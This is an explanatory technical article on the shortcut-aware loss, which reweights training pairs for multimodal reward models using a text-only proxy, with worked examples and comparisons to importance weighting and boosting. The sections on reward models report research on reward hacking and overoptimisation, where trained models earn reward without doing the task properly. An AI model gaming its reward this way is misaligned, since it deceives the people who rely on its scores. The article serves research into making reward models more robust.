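# Reweighting training samples by how well a text-only proxy model predicts them: the shortcut-aware loss and its rationale

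## Reward models, text shortcuts and sample weights

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed the shortcut-aware loss in *The Devil Is in the Details* as a way to train multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about pictures. Such a model can often fit its training data from the wording of the answers alone, and it then makes mistakes on data where the wording gives different clues. The method trains a second model on the text without the pictures, and gives more weight in the first model's training to the examples that the second model predicts poorly. Related methods appeared by 2019 in research on language inference and visual question answering, the two fields where researchers first measured the problem.

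### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model gives each response a numerical score that should reflect how good people would judge it to be. Developers use reward models because they cannot ask a person to judge every response a language model produces during training. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same query and a label marking the one that a human or AI judge preferred. In the multimodal case, an image comes with the query. The data contain no scores, so the model has to learn to score the preferred response higher.

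The standard recipe rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the loss from it. Each response has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, and the probability that the first response wins becomes 1 / (1 + e^(-m)), where m is the first score minus the second. Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability. For a single pair this gives the Bradley-Terry loss:

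loss = log(1 + e^(-m)), where m is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other.

For a pair with m = 2, e^(-2) is about 0.135, so the loss is log(1.135), or about 0.13, and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 88%. If m = -1, the model has ranked the pair the wrong way round. Then e^1 is about 2.718, the loss is log(3.718), or about 1.31, and the probability is 27%. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Li and colleagues train their standard reward models with this loss, and *BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for multimodal reward models, uses it too.

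The formula has no term for the image, so anything that raises the preferred response's score above the other's lowers the loss, even if it is unrelated to what the image shows.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from many fields. One image classifier recognised cows well on grass but not in other settings. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

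Ordinary testing misses this because it uses in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. They are usually a random portion that the developers held back, so the cows in them also stand on grass. The shortcut and the intended rule give different answers only on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source.

Suppose a reward model is trained to compare descriptions of pictures. One picture shows a red bus at a stop and no dog, so the label favours "The bus is red" over "The bus is red, and a brown dog is sitting by its door." If every wrong answer in the dataset was made this way, by adding a false detail to a correct answer, the model can get every pair right without the picture by preferring the answer without the extra clause. But if a new picture does show a brown dog by the door of a red bus, this text shortcut prefers the wrong answer "The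 bus is blue" to the longer, correct one.

Li and colleagues describe a similar real case. In POVID, a preference dataset, the rejected answers are standard answers with hallucinated details inserted, so details irrelevant to the query became a mark of a bad answer. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one such example, their reward model scored the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), the preference data of the reward model IXC-2.5-Reward also have a bias, in text style, because a single model wrote the rejected responses. Differences in length explain little of the shortcut effect in the data that Li and colleagues examined. After they balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in their test sets, models without access to the images lost only a little accuracy.

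A faulty reward model can do damage when it is used to select responses, which is a common use. In best-of-N sampling, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines it, a system generates N candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If a certain wording raises the score, a larger N raises the chance that some candidate has that wording and is wrong. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, write 64 candidates per query. Selecting among them with a standard reward model trained on the dataset RLHF-V gave 39.9 points on the benchmark MM-Vet, compared with 43.4 without selection. A reward model trained on POVID lowered the result on another benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, from 73.3 to 69.6. Selection improved the result in six of their nine comparisons, and the test does not isolate text shortcuts as the cause of the three losses.

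The other common use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters until its responses score higher, so the reward model's mistakes end up in the trained model. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that as training proceeds, the model produces out-of-distribution responses, which were rare or absent in the preference data. The reward model's accuracy on those data is therefore little guarantee of its accuracy on the new responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second reward model in place of human judges and found that too much optimisation, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N, eventually lowered quality as measured by that second model.

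Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with images. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on a reward that scored only the structure of the output and favoured refusals. The reward rose, but a much larger model judged the answers to be almost a point worse on a ten-point scale. It classed 42.6% of them as reward hacking, meaning that they earned reward without doing the task properly. That share was 48.1% when the training data included ambiguous cases. The reward was a fixed rule, so the experiment shows what happens when a model is optimised for a reward that ignores the image, but not how often a learned reward model is that bad.

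### Models that receive part of the input

The direct way to test whether text alone predicts the labels is to train a model on only the text. A model trained on only part of the input is called a partial-input model. The first striking results from such models came from textual entailment, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should give very little information about the answer.

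Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI, a large Stanford dataset, without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers, who read each premise and wrote one hypothesis per label, fell into habits. Many used words such as "nobody" or "no" in contradictions, added a purpose or a cause to make neutral sentences, and replaced specific words with general ones like "animal" to make entailed ones.

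Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model reached 69.00% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.28%. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets and did no better on the other four. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also score high on entailment data written by language models rather than people.

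A model that sees the full input may not use a shortcut that exists in the data. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly, then evaluated three full-input models on each part. The best model scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Some of that gap may come from examples that are difficult for any reader, but its size suggests that the full-input models relied on the same word patterns.

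In visual question answering, a text-only model sees the question without the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that such a model reached 48.21% on the VQA dataset, compared with 27.38% for always giving the most common answer. People wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower mostly when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

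Goyal and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut from the data. For each question, they asked workers to find a similar image with a different answer, so that a model could not get both right from the question alone. This weakened the shortcut, but the question-only model still reached 43.01%, and workers could find no suitable image for 22% of the questions. Collecting around 480,000 new images is also expensive, which is one reason to change the training procedure instead.

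Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged the questions, without changing the images, so that the most common answers differed between training and test. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A question-only model that had scored 48.23% on the original data fell to 20.16%. MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge, could use the images but still fell from 60.97% to 34.39%, almost as large a drop in points. The new test is deliberately hard, because relying on answer frequencies from training now leads to wrong answers, but a model that based its answers on the images should have lost far less.

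Newer models still have this problem. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on geometry problems, with every training image replaced by a grey canvas. When tested with real images, the model with three billion parameters still improved about half as much as it did when trained with real images, and the model with seven billion improved nearly four fifths as much. The smaller model's improvement mostly disappeared when Ye and colleagues also removed the test images. This means that the model did use images during testing, but much of its improvement had not come from seeing them in training.

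### Sample weights and detached weights

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the opposite way. A sample weight is a number that multiplies one example's loss, so it scales that example's gradient by the same factor without changing its direction. A weight of 0.5 halves the example's contribution to the update, and a weight of 3 has the same effect as including three copies of the example.

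Weights matter because training examples can push the model in opposite directions. In the invented bus example, suppose that nine training pairs push the model towards the rule about extra clauses, while a tenth, where the extra detail is true, pushes against it as hard as each of the nine pushes towards it. Without weights, the total push towards the shortcut is nine times as strong as the push against it. If each of the nine gets a weight of 0.1 and the tenth gets 0.9, the pushes cancel, and the model can lower the loss on all ten pairs only by using the picture.

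The Bradley-Terry loss already emphasises badly fitted pairs to some extent. Its slope with respect to the score difference m has size 1 / (1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.73 at m = -1, so the wrongly ranked pair produces a gradient about six times as large. A sample weight multiplies this existing gradient.

Setting a weight to zero deletes the example, and Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting examples can create new shortcuts. If one removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so its presence becomes evidence against contradiction. Reducing weights without setting them to zero carries a milder form of the same risk.

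Some weights are fixed before training. Others depend on the current output of the model being trained, so the weight w changes with the parameters, as the loss L does. By the product rule, the gradient of w × L is then w times the gradient of L, plus L times the gradient of w. The second term is a problem because training can reduce the weighted loss by shrinking the weight, without fitting the example any better. Li and colleagues remove this term by detaching the weight, which means treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. The software still recomputes the weight at the next step. For example, with one parameter t, a loss of t² and a weight of t, the derivative of the product t³ at t = 1 is 3, but with the weight detached it is 2.

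### Weights from a proxy

Proxy weighting trains a proxy model on only part of the input, to stand in for the shortcut. The examples that the proxy gets right receive less weight in training the main model, which receives the whole input. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) did this for entailment in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, using a proxy that received only the hypothesis. They kept the proxy's own loss from changing any parameters it shared with the main model, and discarded the proxy after training. Li and colleagues applied the idea to multimodal reward models, using as the proxy a second reward model that receives the query and the answers but not the image.

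## How the shortcut-aware loss computes its weights

The shortcut-aware loss weights each preference pair by comparing the main model's loss on that pair with the text-only proxy's. Both models train in the same run, so the weight depends on how far each has been trained when the pair comes up.

### Training the two models together

Li and colleagues start both models from the parameters of InternVL2-8B. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the last hidden states into one score. During training, they freeze the vision encoder, which converts the image into a form the language model can process, and update the language model, the new scoring layer and the layer that connects the language model to the vision encoder.

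Each training step then works as follows:

1. The main model scores the two answers in each pair with the image, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss L.
2. The proxy scores the same two answers without the image, which gives a second Bradley-Terry loss, L_t.
3. The software computes the pair's Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC) from the two losses and detaches it, so that it acts as a constant in this step.
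4. The main model's parameters change so as to reduce SFC × L, averaged over the batch, and the proxy's parameters change so as to reduce L_t.

The coefficient is the proxy's share of the two losses:

SFC = L_t / (L + L_t)

The SFC lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom by L_t gives 1 / (1 + L/L_t), so only the ratio of the losses matters. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) had already used the same ratio to train image classifiers in *Learning from Failure*. Li and colleagues interpret a high SFC as a sign that the text is not enough to predict the preference and the model needs the image, and a low SFC as a sign that the text is enough. The formula is not specific to text, and they suggest using a different proxy, such as an image-only model, where the shortcut lies elsewhere.

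The proxy is discarded after training, and the main model runs exactly like a standard reward model. The extra computation is therefore limited to training, which has to update two models instead of one.

Li and colleagues train on each dataset for one pass, in batches of 256 pairs for POVID and 128 for RLHF-V, for a total of about 64 updates on POVID and 41 on RLHF-V. Each pair therefore gets its weight only once, from the two models as they are at that point in training. If neither model yet prefers one answer to the other, both losses are 0.69 and the weight is 0.5, whatever the text contains.

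### Four pairs

The table shows the weight for four invented pairs, calculated from each model's margin, the score difference m in the Bradley-Terry loss. The slope is that loss's gradient factor, 1 / (1 + e^m), at the main model's margin. The last column multiplies the slope by the SFC to show how strongly each pair pushes the main model to raise its margin.

| Pair | Main margin | Proxy margin | L | L_t | SFC | Slope | SFC × slope |
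|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Only the main model right | 2 | -1 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Both models wrong | -1 | -1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Main model undecided, proxy right | 0 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The pair that both models get right has a weight of 0.50, even though the text alone is enough to solve it. It has little influence on training because its slope is small, as it would be under the ordinary loss. The weight is low only where the proxy predicts better than the main model.

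A sample can also get a high weight when the text is sufficient. With a main margin of 6 and a proxy margin of 3, the proxy gives the correct preference a probability of 95%. The SFC is still 0.95, because the main model's loss is about twenty times smaller than the proxy's. When both margins are large and positive, each loss is close to e^(-margin), so the weight depends almost entirely on the difference between the margins.

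The pair that both models get wrong has the largest effect on training, although it doesn't have the highest weight in the table. It supplies 69% of the total push from the four pairs, up from 52% under the ordinary loss. The pair with the highest weight, which only the main model gets right, supplies 20%, up from 9%. The largest change is in the pair on which the main model is undecided and the proxy is right, whose share drops from 36% to 6%.

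This follows because the Bradley-Terry slope never exceeds the loss L. The weighted push therefore never exceeds L × L_t / (L + L_t), which is always less than the smaller of the two losses. A pair can produce a large push only if both models have a high loss on it. Some such pairs need the image in a way that the main model has not yet learned. Others may have the wrong label, and the SFC can't distinguish the two kinds.

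The invented bus dataset shows how low weights can steer a model away from a shortcut. In nine pairs out of ten, the answer with an extra clause is wrong. A text-only model using this rule can do no better than give it a probability of 90%, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2 on the nine pairs and -2.2 on the tenth. Suppose that the proxy has reached this point while the main model is still undecided on all ten. Under the ordinary loss, each pair pushes with a strength of 0.5. Nine pairs push towards the rule and one pushes against it, for a net push of 4.0, while all ten push towards using the picture, for a total of 5.0. The SFC weights are 0.13 for each of the nine pairs and 0.77 for the tenth, which reduces the net push towards the rule to 0.21 and the push towards the picture to 0.98. The push towards the rule therefore falls from four fifths of the push towards the picture to about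 one fifth.

### What the weighted loss minimises

Because the weight is detached, the gradient that the main model receives is not the gradient of SFC × L. It is the gradient of another function. If L_t is held fixed, that function is

L_t × log(1 + L/L_t).

Its derivative with respect to L is 1 / (1 + L/L_t), which is the SFC, so a small step on the detached loss is the same as a small step on this one.

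Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) worked out the general rule behind this in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?* In self-paced learning, a model trains first on the examples it already fits well and gradually takes in harder ones. The weights fall as the model's own loss rises, and each update treats them as constants. They proved that this training minimises a hidden loss, the integral of the weight over the loss. At each step the weighted loss, up to a constant, is a straight line that touches the hidden loss at its current value and lies on or above it everywhere else, so lowering the line also lowers the hidden loss. One of the weights they derived is logarithmic, and it is exactly the SFC when its threshold is set to zero and its scale parameter to 1/L_t.

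The hidden loss is concave, so it rises ever more slowly as L grows. When L is far below L_t, the hidden loss nearly equals L. For the pair that only the main model gets right, L is 0.127 and the hidden loss is 0.121. When L is far above L_t, the hidden loss grows only logarithmically. For the pair on which the main model is undecided and the proxy is right, L is 0.69 and the hidden loss is 0.13. The proxy's loss sets the level above which further errors by the main model count for less and less.

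Meng and colleagues argued that self-paced learning copes well with outliers and wrong labels because this flattening gives examples with very large losses little effect. In the shortcut-aware loss, it has the same effect on any pair that the proxy predicts easily. If the proxy's margin is 3, the weighted push on the main model never exceeds about 0.04, and it is largest when the main model's margin is around 1. If the main model gets such a pair badly wrong, with a margin of -3, the push is only 0.015, compared with 0.95 without the weighting. The smaller push helps if the pair's label is wrong or the pair only teaches a shortcut, but it does harm if the text pattern is valid there and the main model has misread the image.

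The proof covers a fixed weight function, but the proxy keeps learning, so L_t changes from one step to the next. Training therefore does not reliably reduce any single function. When the proxy improves on a pair, both the hidden loss and the weighted loss SFC × L fall, even if the main model has not changed, so a falling weighted loss is poor evidence that the main model is improving.

Without detachment, the main model would receive the gradient of L × L_t / (L + L_t). By the product rule, the factor on the gradient of L would be SFC - SFC × (1 - SFC), which is SFC squared. This factor is positive, so raising L to shrink the weight would not lower the weighted loss. Squaring would, however, reduce low weights proportionally more than high ones. The factor would fall from 0.91 to 0.83 for the first pair, from 0.50 to 0.25 for the two middle pairs, and from 0.07 to 0.004 for the last. The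 hidden loss would also level off completely, since L × L_t / (L + L_t) never exceeds L_t.

Removing the detachment would also change how the proxy is trained. The weighted loss falls when L_t falls, so its gradient would train the proxy to lower its loss on the pairs where the main model does worse than the proxy. With detachment, the proxy learns only from its own loss.

### When the main model copies the proxy

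If the main model ignores the image and gives every pair the same margin as the proxy does, the two losses are equal and every SFC is 1/2. The shortcut-aware loss is then half the ordinary loss, and its gradient points in the same direction. The halving has little effect because Li and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Only differences between the weights can change what the model learns, so the method depends on the image making the two models differ.

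Multimodal models often make little use of one of their inputs. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) trained dozens of models on each of several tasks, with a range of learning rates, and found that many relied on one type of input and ignored the other. On the datasets in Li and colleagues' study, a model could ignore the images and still score nearly as well, since removing them from both training and testing lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

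In the bus example, a main model that could use only the text would still end up at the proxy's margins of 2.2 and -2.2. The weights would slow it down because the net push towards the rule is small from the start, but that push reaches zero only when the main model's margins match the proxy's. At that point every weight is 1/2, and the pushes towards and against the rule cancel. The push towards the picture is still 0.9, half of what the ordinary loss would give, so the model can leave this state if it is able to use the picture, but the weighting gives it no special help.

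The weights can amplify a difference that the image makes between the two models' losses, but they don't create it. They therefore help only once the image has begun to affect the main model's predictions. If the image lowers the main model's loss on a pair below the proxy's, the weight on that pair rises above 1/2, and similar pairs gain influence over later updates. If the proxy predicts a pair easily and the main model has a higher loss on it, the weight drops below 1/2.

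The weights also depend on when each model learns the shortcut. In the bus example, they steered training strongly because the proxy had finished learning the rule before the main model started learning it. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the proxy has no such lead because both models start from the same parameters and train on the same pairs. Both may learn an easy text pattern within the same few updates, and the weights would then stay close to 1/2 while the shortcut forms. Li and colleagues do not report how the SFC values were distributed during training. Their gains on out-of-distribution data suggest that the two models diverged, but do not show when or on which pairs.

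### The information argument

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the coefficient. It uses conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a label that remains after one has observed something else. Let H(Y|T) be the uncertainty about the preference label Y that remains given the text T, and H(Y|T,V) what remains given both the text and the image V. The difference between them, I(V;Y|T), is the information that the image adds to the text. Li and colleagues define rho as the share of the remaining uncertainty that the image removes:

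rho = I(V;Y|T) / H(Y|T)

A model's average loss is never lower than the matching entropy, and equals it only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose that both models have reached this ideal. Then L_t is H(Y|T), and L is H(Y|T,V), which by the definition of rho is (1 - rho) × H(Y|T). Putting these into the formula for the coefficient, H(Y|T) cancels and leaves

SFC = 1 / (2 - rho).

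The SFC always rises with rho, from 1/2 when the image adds nothing (rho = 0) to 1 when the image settles everything the text left open (rho = 1). Li and colleagues conclude from this that the samples that most need the image get the highest weights. In a second argument, they connect the weights to training for worst-case performance.

A version of the argument still holds for real models, which never reach the ideal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces entropy with the lowest average loss that any model in a chosen family can reach. The usable information in an input is how much that loss falls when the models receive the input. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but a model that cannot decrypt it can't use any of it. Usable information equals ordinary information only if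 the family contains every possible model.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to what one input adds beyond another. They trained one model on a baseline input and another on both the baseline and the new input, then subtracted the results. If the second model didn't also receive the baseline, it could do worse for lack of information the baseline supplies, and the difference would understate what the new input adds. Li and colleagues' two models have the same arrangement, with the text as the baseline and the image as the new input. Using the same architecture for both is also important, because a smaller proxy could have a higher loss just from being a weaker model, and the SFC would count that extra loss as a need for the image.

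The entailment dataset SNLI provides a rough example of the formula's value when the second input matters. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) measured how much information about the label the language model BERT-base could use, and found about 0.57 bits in the hypothesis alone and about 1.19 in the premise and hypothesis together. Three equally common labels carry 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so about 1.01 bits remain after the hypothesis and 0.40 after both sentences. The premise removes about 61% of the uncertainty that remains after the hypothesis, which gives an SFC of 0.72. On preference data where the image adds almost nothing to the text, the formula gives a value close to 1/2.

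### From averages to single pairs

The entropies in this argument are averages over a whole dataset, whereas the shortcut-aware loss weights each pair separately. For the four invented pairs, the average loss is 0.55 for the main model and 0.68 for the proxy, so rho is 0.20 and the formula gives 0.56. The actual weights range from 0.07 to 0.91 and average 0.49. The formula cannot give a value below 1/2, because on average an image cannot take information away from an ideal model.

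Ethayarajh and colleagues defined pointwise usable information as the log probability that a model with the input gives to the correct label, minus the log probability that a model without the input gives to it. This value can be negative for a single example, although its average over the data cannot be negative for the best models in the family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a negative value as a case where the model does better by ignoring the input. One of Ethayarajh and colleagues' examples is the sentence "Cynthia chewed", which a dataset of grammatical judgements labels as ungrammatical. Its value was -3.5 bits, meaning that BERT-base gave this label about one-eleventh of the probability when it had the sentence as input that a model without the sentence did. The label may well be wrong, since "chew" can be used without an object.

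In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) used the pointwise form of Hewitt and colleagues' measure to judge written explanations. They took the loss of a model that received only a restatement of the question and answer, and subtracted the loss of a model that received an explanation. An explanation that added nothing scored about zero, and one that did not support the answer scored below zero. Replacing the restatement with the text and the explanation with the image gives L_t - L.

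The SFC is above 1/2 exactly when L_t - L is positive, and below 1/2 when it is negative. If rho is redefined as (L_t - L) / L_t, the formula 1 / (2 - rho) holds exactly for every pair at any point in training. This follows from algebra alone, regardless of how well the models fit. But the redefined rho has no lower limit, so it is no longer a share between 0 and 1. It is about -13 for the pair on which the main model is undecided and the proxy is right. The theoretical argument therefore depends on interpreting this number as the information in the image, and that interpretation is often wrong for a single pair.

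A negative value can arise in at least three ways. The main model may not yet have learned a text pattern that the proxy has learned, which is the case the method is designed for. The image may contradict a wrong label that the text supports, in which case the low weight helps by reducing the label's influence. The main model may also have misinterpreted the image, in which case the low weight reduces the correction it needs.

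L_t - L and the SFC can also rank pairs differently. For the pair with margins of 6 and 3, L_t - L is only 0.05, but the SFC is 0.95. For the pair with margins of 2 and -1, L_t - L is 1.19 and the SFC is 0.91. The image appears to supply about 25 times as much information about the second pair, yet the first gets the higher weight because the SFC measures the proportion by which the loss falls, not the amount. The slope limits the effect of that higher weight, since the first pair pushes the main model with a strength of only 0.002.

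The reliability of individual values depends on how the model was trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues computed theirs on held-out data because overfitting distorts the estimates. In their tests on SNLI, usable information had fallen to its lowest level by the tenth epoch, when accuracy was only slightly below its peak. Li and colleagues largely avoid overfitting by making a single pass over the data, so each loss comes from a model that has not yet trained on that pair. Some pairs can still share an image, because VLFeedback has four answers for each query. Many of the weights also come from models that are still badly underfitted.

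Pointwise values are also noisier where there is less information. Values from different models had a correlation above 0.80 on SNLI, which is rich in usable information, and between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset, which has less. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the correlation to approach zero for a dataset with none. They did not test the information that one input adds beyond another, but the same reasoning applies. On preference data where the image adds little to the text, much of the variation in the SFC probably comes from chance differences between the two models.

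## Proxy weights compared with importance weighting and hard-example mining

Statisticians weight samples to correct for data drawn from the wrong population, and since the 1990s developers of classifiers have used weights to concentrate training on mistakes. The shortcut-aware loss resembles both practices. However, it differs from importance weighting because it removes only part of a text pattern, and from hard-example mining because it lowers a pair's weight as the main model's loss on that pair grows.

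### Importance weights

An importance weight is the ratio of an example's probability under a target distribution to its probability under the training distribution. Suppose a fifth of the training photographs were taken at night, but half of the photographs the model sees in use will be night photographs. Each night photograph in the training data then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each day photograph gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average loss on the training data equals, in expectation, the average loss under the target distribution. This works only if everything in the target also occurs in the training data, because reweighting can't add missing examples.

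Shimodaira analysed importance weights in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the relation between input and output stays the same. The weights then matter mainly when the model is too simple to express that relation. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line cannot match the whole curve, so the weights determine where it fits poorly.

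A text shortcut is a different kind of shift, because the relation between text and label itself changes. The target here is a distribution in which the text says nothing about the label. Write t for the text, v for the image and y for the label. The target keeps each text and each label as common as before but makes them independent, so their joint probability is p(t) × p(y). It also keeps the same mix of images for each combination of text and label. The weight is then

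p(v|t,y) × p(t) × p(y) / [p(v|t,y) × p(t) × p(y|t)] = p(y) / p(y|t).

The image term cancels, so a text-only model is enough to compute the weight. In preference data, the label records which of two answers was preferred. If the order of the answers is random, each label has a probability of 1/2, and the weight is 0.5/p, where p is the proxy's probability for the recorded label.

The balancing weight changes what an ideal model would predict. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a label are the odds from the text multiplied by the odds from the image. Suppose the text favours answer A by 19 to 1 and the image favours answer B by 4 to 1. A model that fits the unweighted data perfectly gives A odds of 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. With the balancing weight, the text odds become 1 to 1, and the model gives B a probability of 80%. If the image fully determines the answer, the ideal prediction is the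 same with or without weights, and the weights can only affect how a real model learns it.

### How much of the text pattern each weight removes

Suppose 100 preference pairs have the same text pattern. The label agrees with the pattern in 95 of them and disagrees in the other five, which are the bias-conflicting pairs. We assume that the proxy is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies, so p is 0.95 for the 95 pairs and 0.05 for the five. For the SFC, we also assume that the main model has the same loss on all 100 pairs. The last column of the table compares the total weight of these 100 pairs with that of 100 pairs whose text does not help predict the label.

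| Weight | Each of the 95 | Each of the 5 | Share of weight on the 95 | Total relative to uninformative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 0.5/p | 0.53 | 10 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 - p | 0.05 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.19 |
| (1 - p)² | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 5% | 0.19 |
| SFC, main loss 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.81 | 62% | 0.21 |
| SFC, main loss 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 87% | 0.42 |

The weight 0.5/p balances the labels without changing the mix of texts. The weight 1 - p also balances the labels (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75), but it reduces the total influence of predictable texts to about a fifth. This is a disadvantage if such texts are common in use and the model still has something to learn from them.

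Squaring 1 - p overcorrects. The pattern now predicts the label only 5% of the time, so a model can use the opposite of the pattern as a new shortcut. If the image favours the pattern's label by 4 to 1, an ideal model trained with these weights still prefers the other label, by 19 to 4. In general, if the pattern's original odds are p/(1 - p), the weight (1 - p)^γ changes them to [p/(1 - p)]^(1 - γ). Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use this weight with γ = 2 as their default and call the result debiased focal loss. *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias* (Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023) restricts the exponent to at most 1, so with two labels and a calibrated proxy its weight never reverses the pattern. With an exponent of 0.5, the pattern would still predict the label 81% of the time.

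The balance at γ = 1 depends on having two labels. Entailment has three, and if their probabilities given the text are 90%, 5% and 5%, the weight 1 - p gives the first label 49% of the total weight rather than a third. The weight p(y)/p(y|t) balances any number of labels.

The SFC leaves much of the pattern in place, and more of it as the main model's loss falls. The proxy's loss is 0.051 on the 95 pairs and 3.00 on the five. If the main model gives both labels equal probability, its loss is 0.69, and the pattern still predicts the label in 62% of the weighted data. As the main model's loss falls, both weights rise towards 1, and this share increases to 87% at a loss of 0.10 and 94% at 0.01. The SFC would balance the labels exactly only if the main model's loss were about 1.37 on every pair, which means giving each correct label a probability of about 25%.

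In the earlier case where the image favoured B by 4 to 1, an ideal model would still choose B, with a probability of 71%, if the weights were fixed at the 62% level. It would choose A, with a probability of 62%, if they were fixed at the 87% level. The correction is therefore strongest early in training, while the main model is undecided, provided the proxy has already learned the pattern.

Li and colleagues correctly describe their method as a shift in the training distribution, obtained by dividing each SFC by the average SFC, but any positive weights define a new distribution in this way. The distribution defined by the SFC keeps part of the dependence between text and label, and it changes whenever either model changes.

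### Calibration and rare pairs

These figures all change if the proxy is miscalibrated. Suppose it gives the usual label a probability of 80% when the true figure is 95%. Both 0.5/p and 1 - p then leave the usual label with 83% of the total weight. If the proxy is overconfident and gives 99%, both reduce that share to 16%, so weighting meant to balance the labels puts the usual label in the minority. A proxy tends to be underconfident midway through training, and is overconfident on its training data once it has memorised them.

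Even a perfectly calibrated proxy can't make up for a shortage of bias-conflicting pairs. In the example, 0.5/p gives half the total weight to five pairs. The effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares) is 19 for these 100 pairs. If two of the five are mislabeled, they carry a fifth of the total weight.

The POVID dataset is a more extreme case. Li and colleagues' text-only model got 99.5% of its held-out pairs right. If the training set of 16,336 pairs is similar, the model would get only about 80 of them wrong, and a balancing weight would give each of those about 200 times the weight of any other pair. If the text predicted every label, no weight could separate text from label, because the training data would contain no counterexamples. The SFC avoids extreme values because it never exceeds 1, but it is less effective at removing the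 link between text and label.

### Hard-example mining

Hard-example mining gives more training to the examples on which the model being trained has high loss. An early and influential method of this kind is AdaBoost, from Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. It combines many weak classifiers, each only somewhat better than chance, into a strong one. Each round has three steps:

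1. Train a weak classifier on the weighted examples and measure its weighted error rate, e.
2. Multiply the weight of every example it classified correctly by e/(1 - e), then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Add the classifier to the final vote, with more influence the lower its error rate.

If e is 0.2, the factor is 0.25. This reduces the weight of the correctly classified examples from 80% of the original total to 20%, which equals the weight of the misclassified examples. After rescaling, each group has half the weight, so the old classifier is right exactly half the time on the new weights, and the next one has to find a different rule. *intro to boosting* explains that "Ada" stands for "adaptive" because the method adapts to each classifier's error rate and needs no bound on it in advance.

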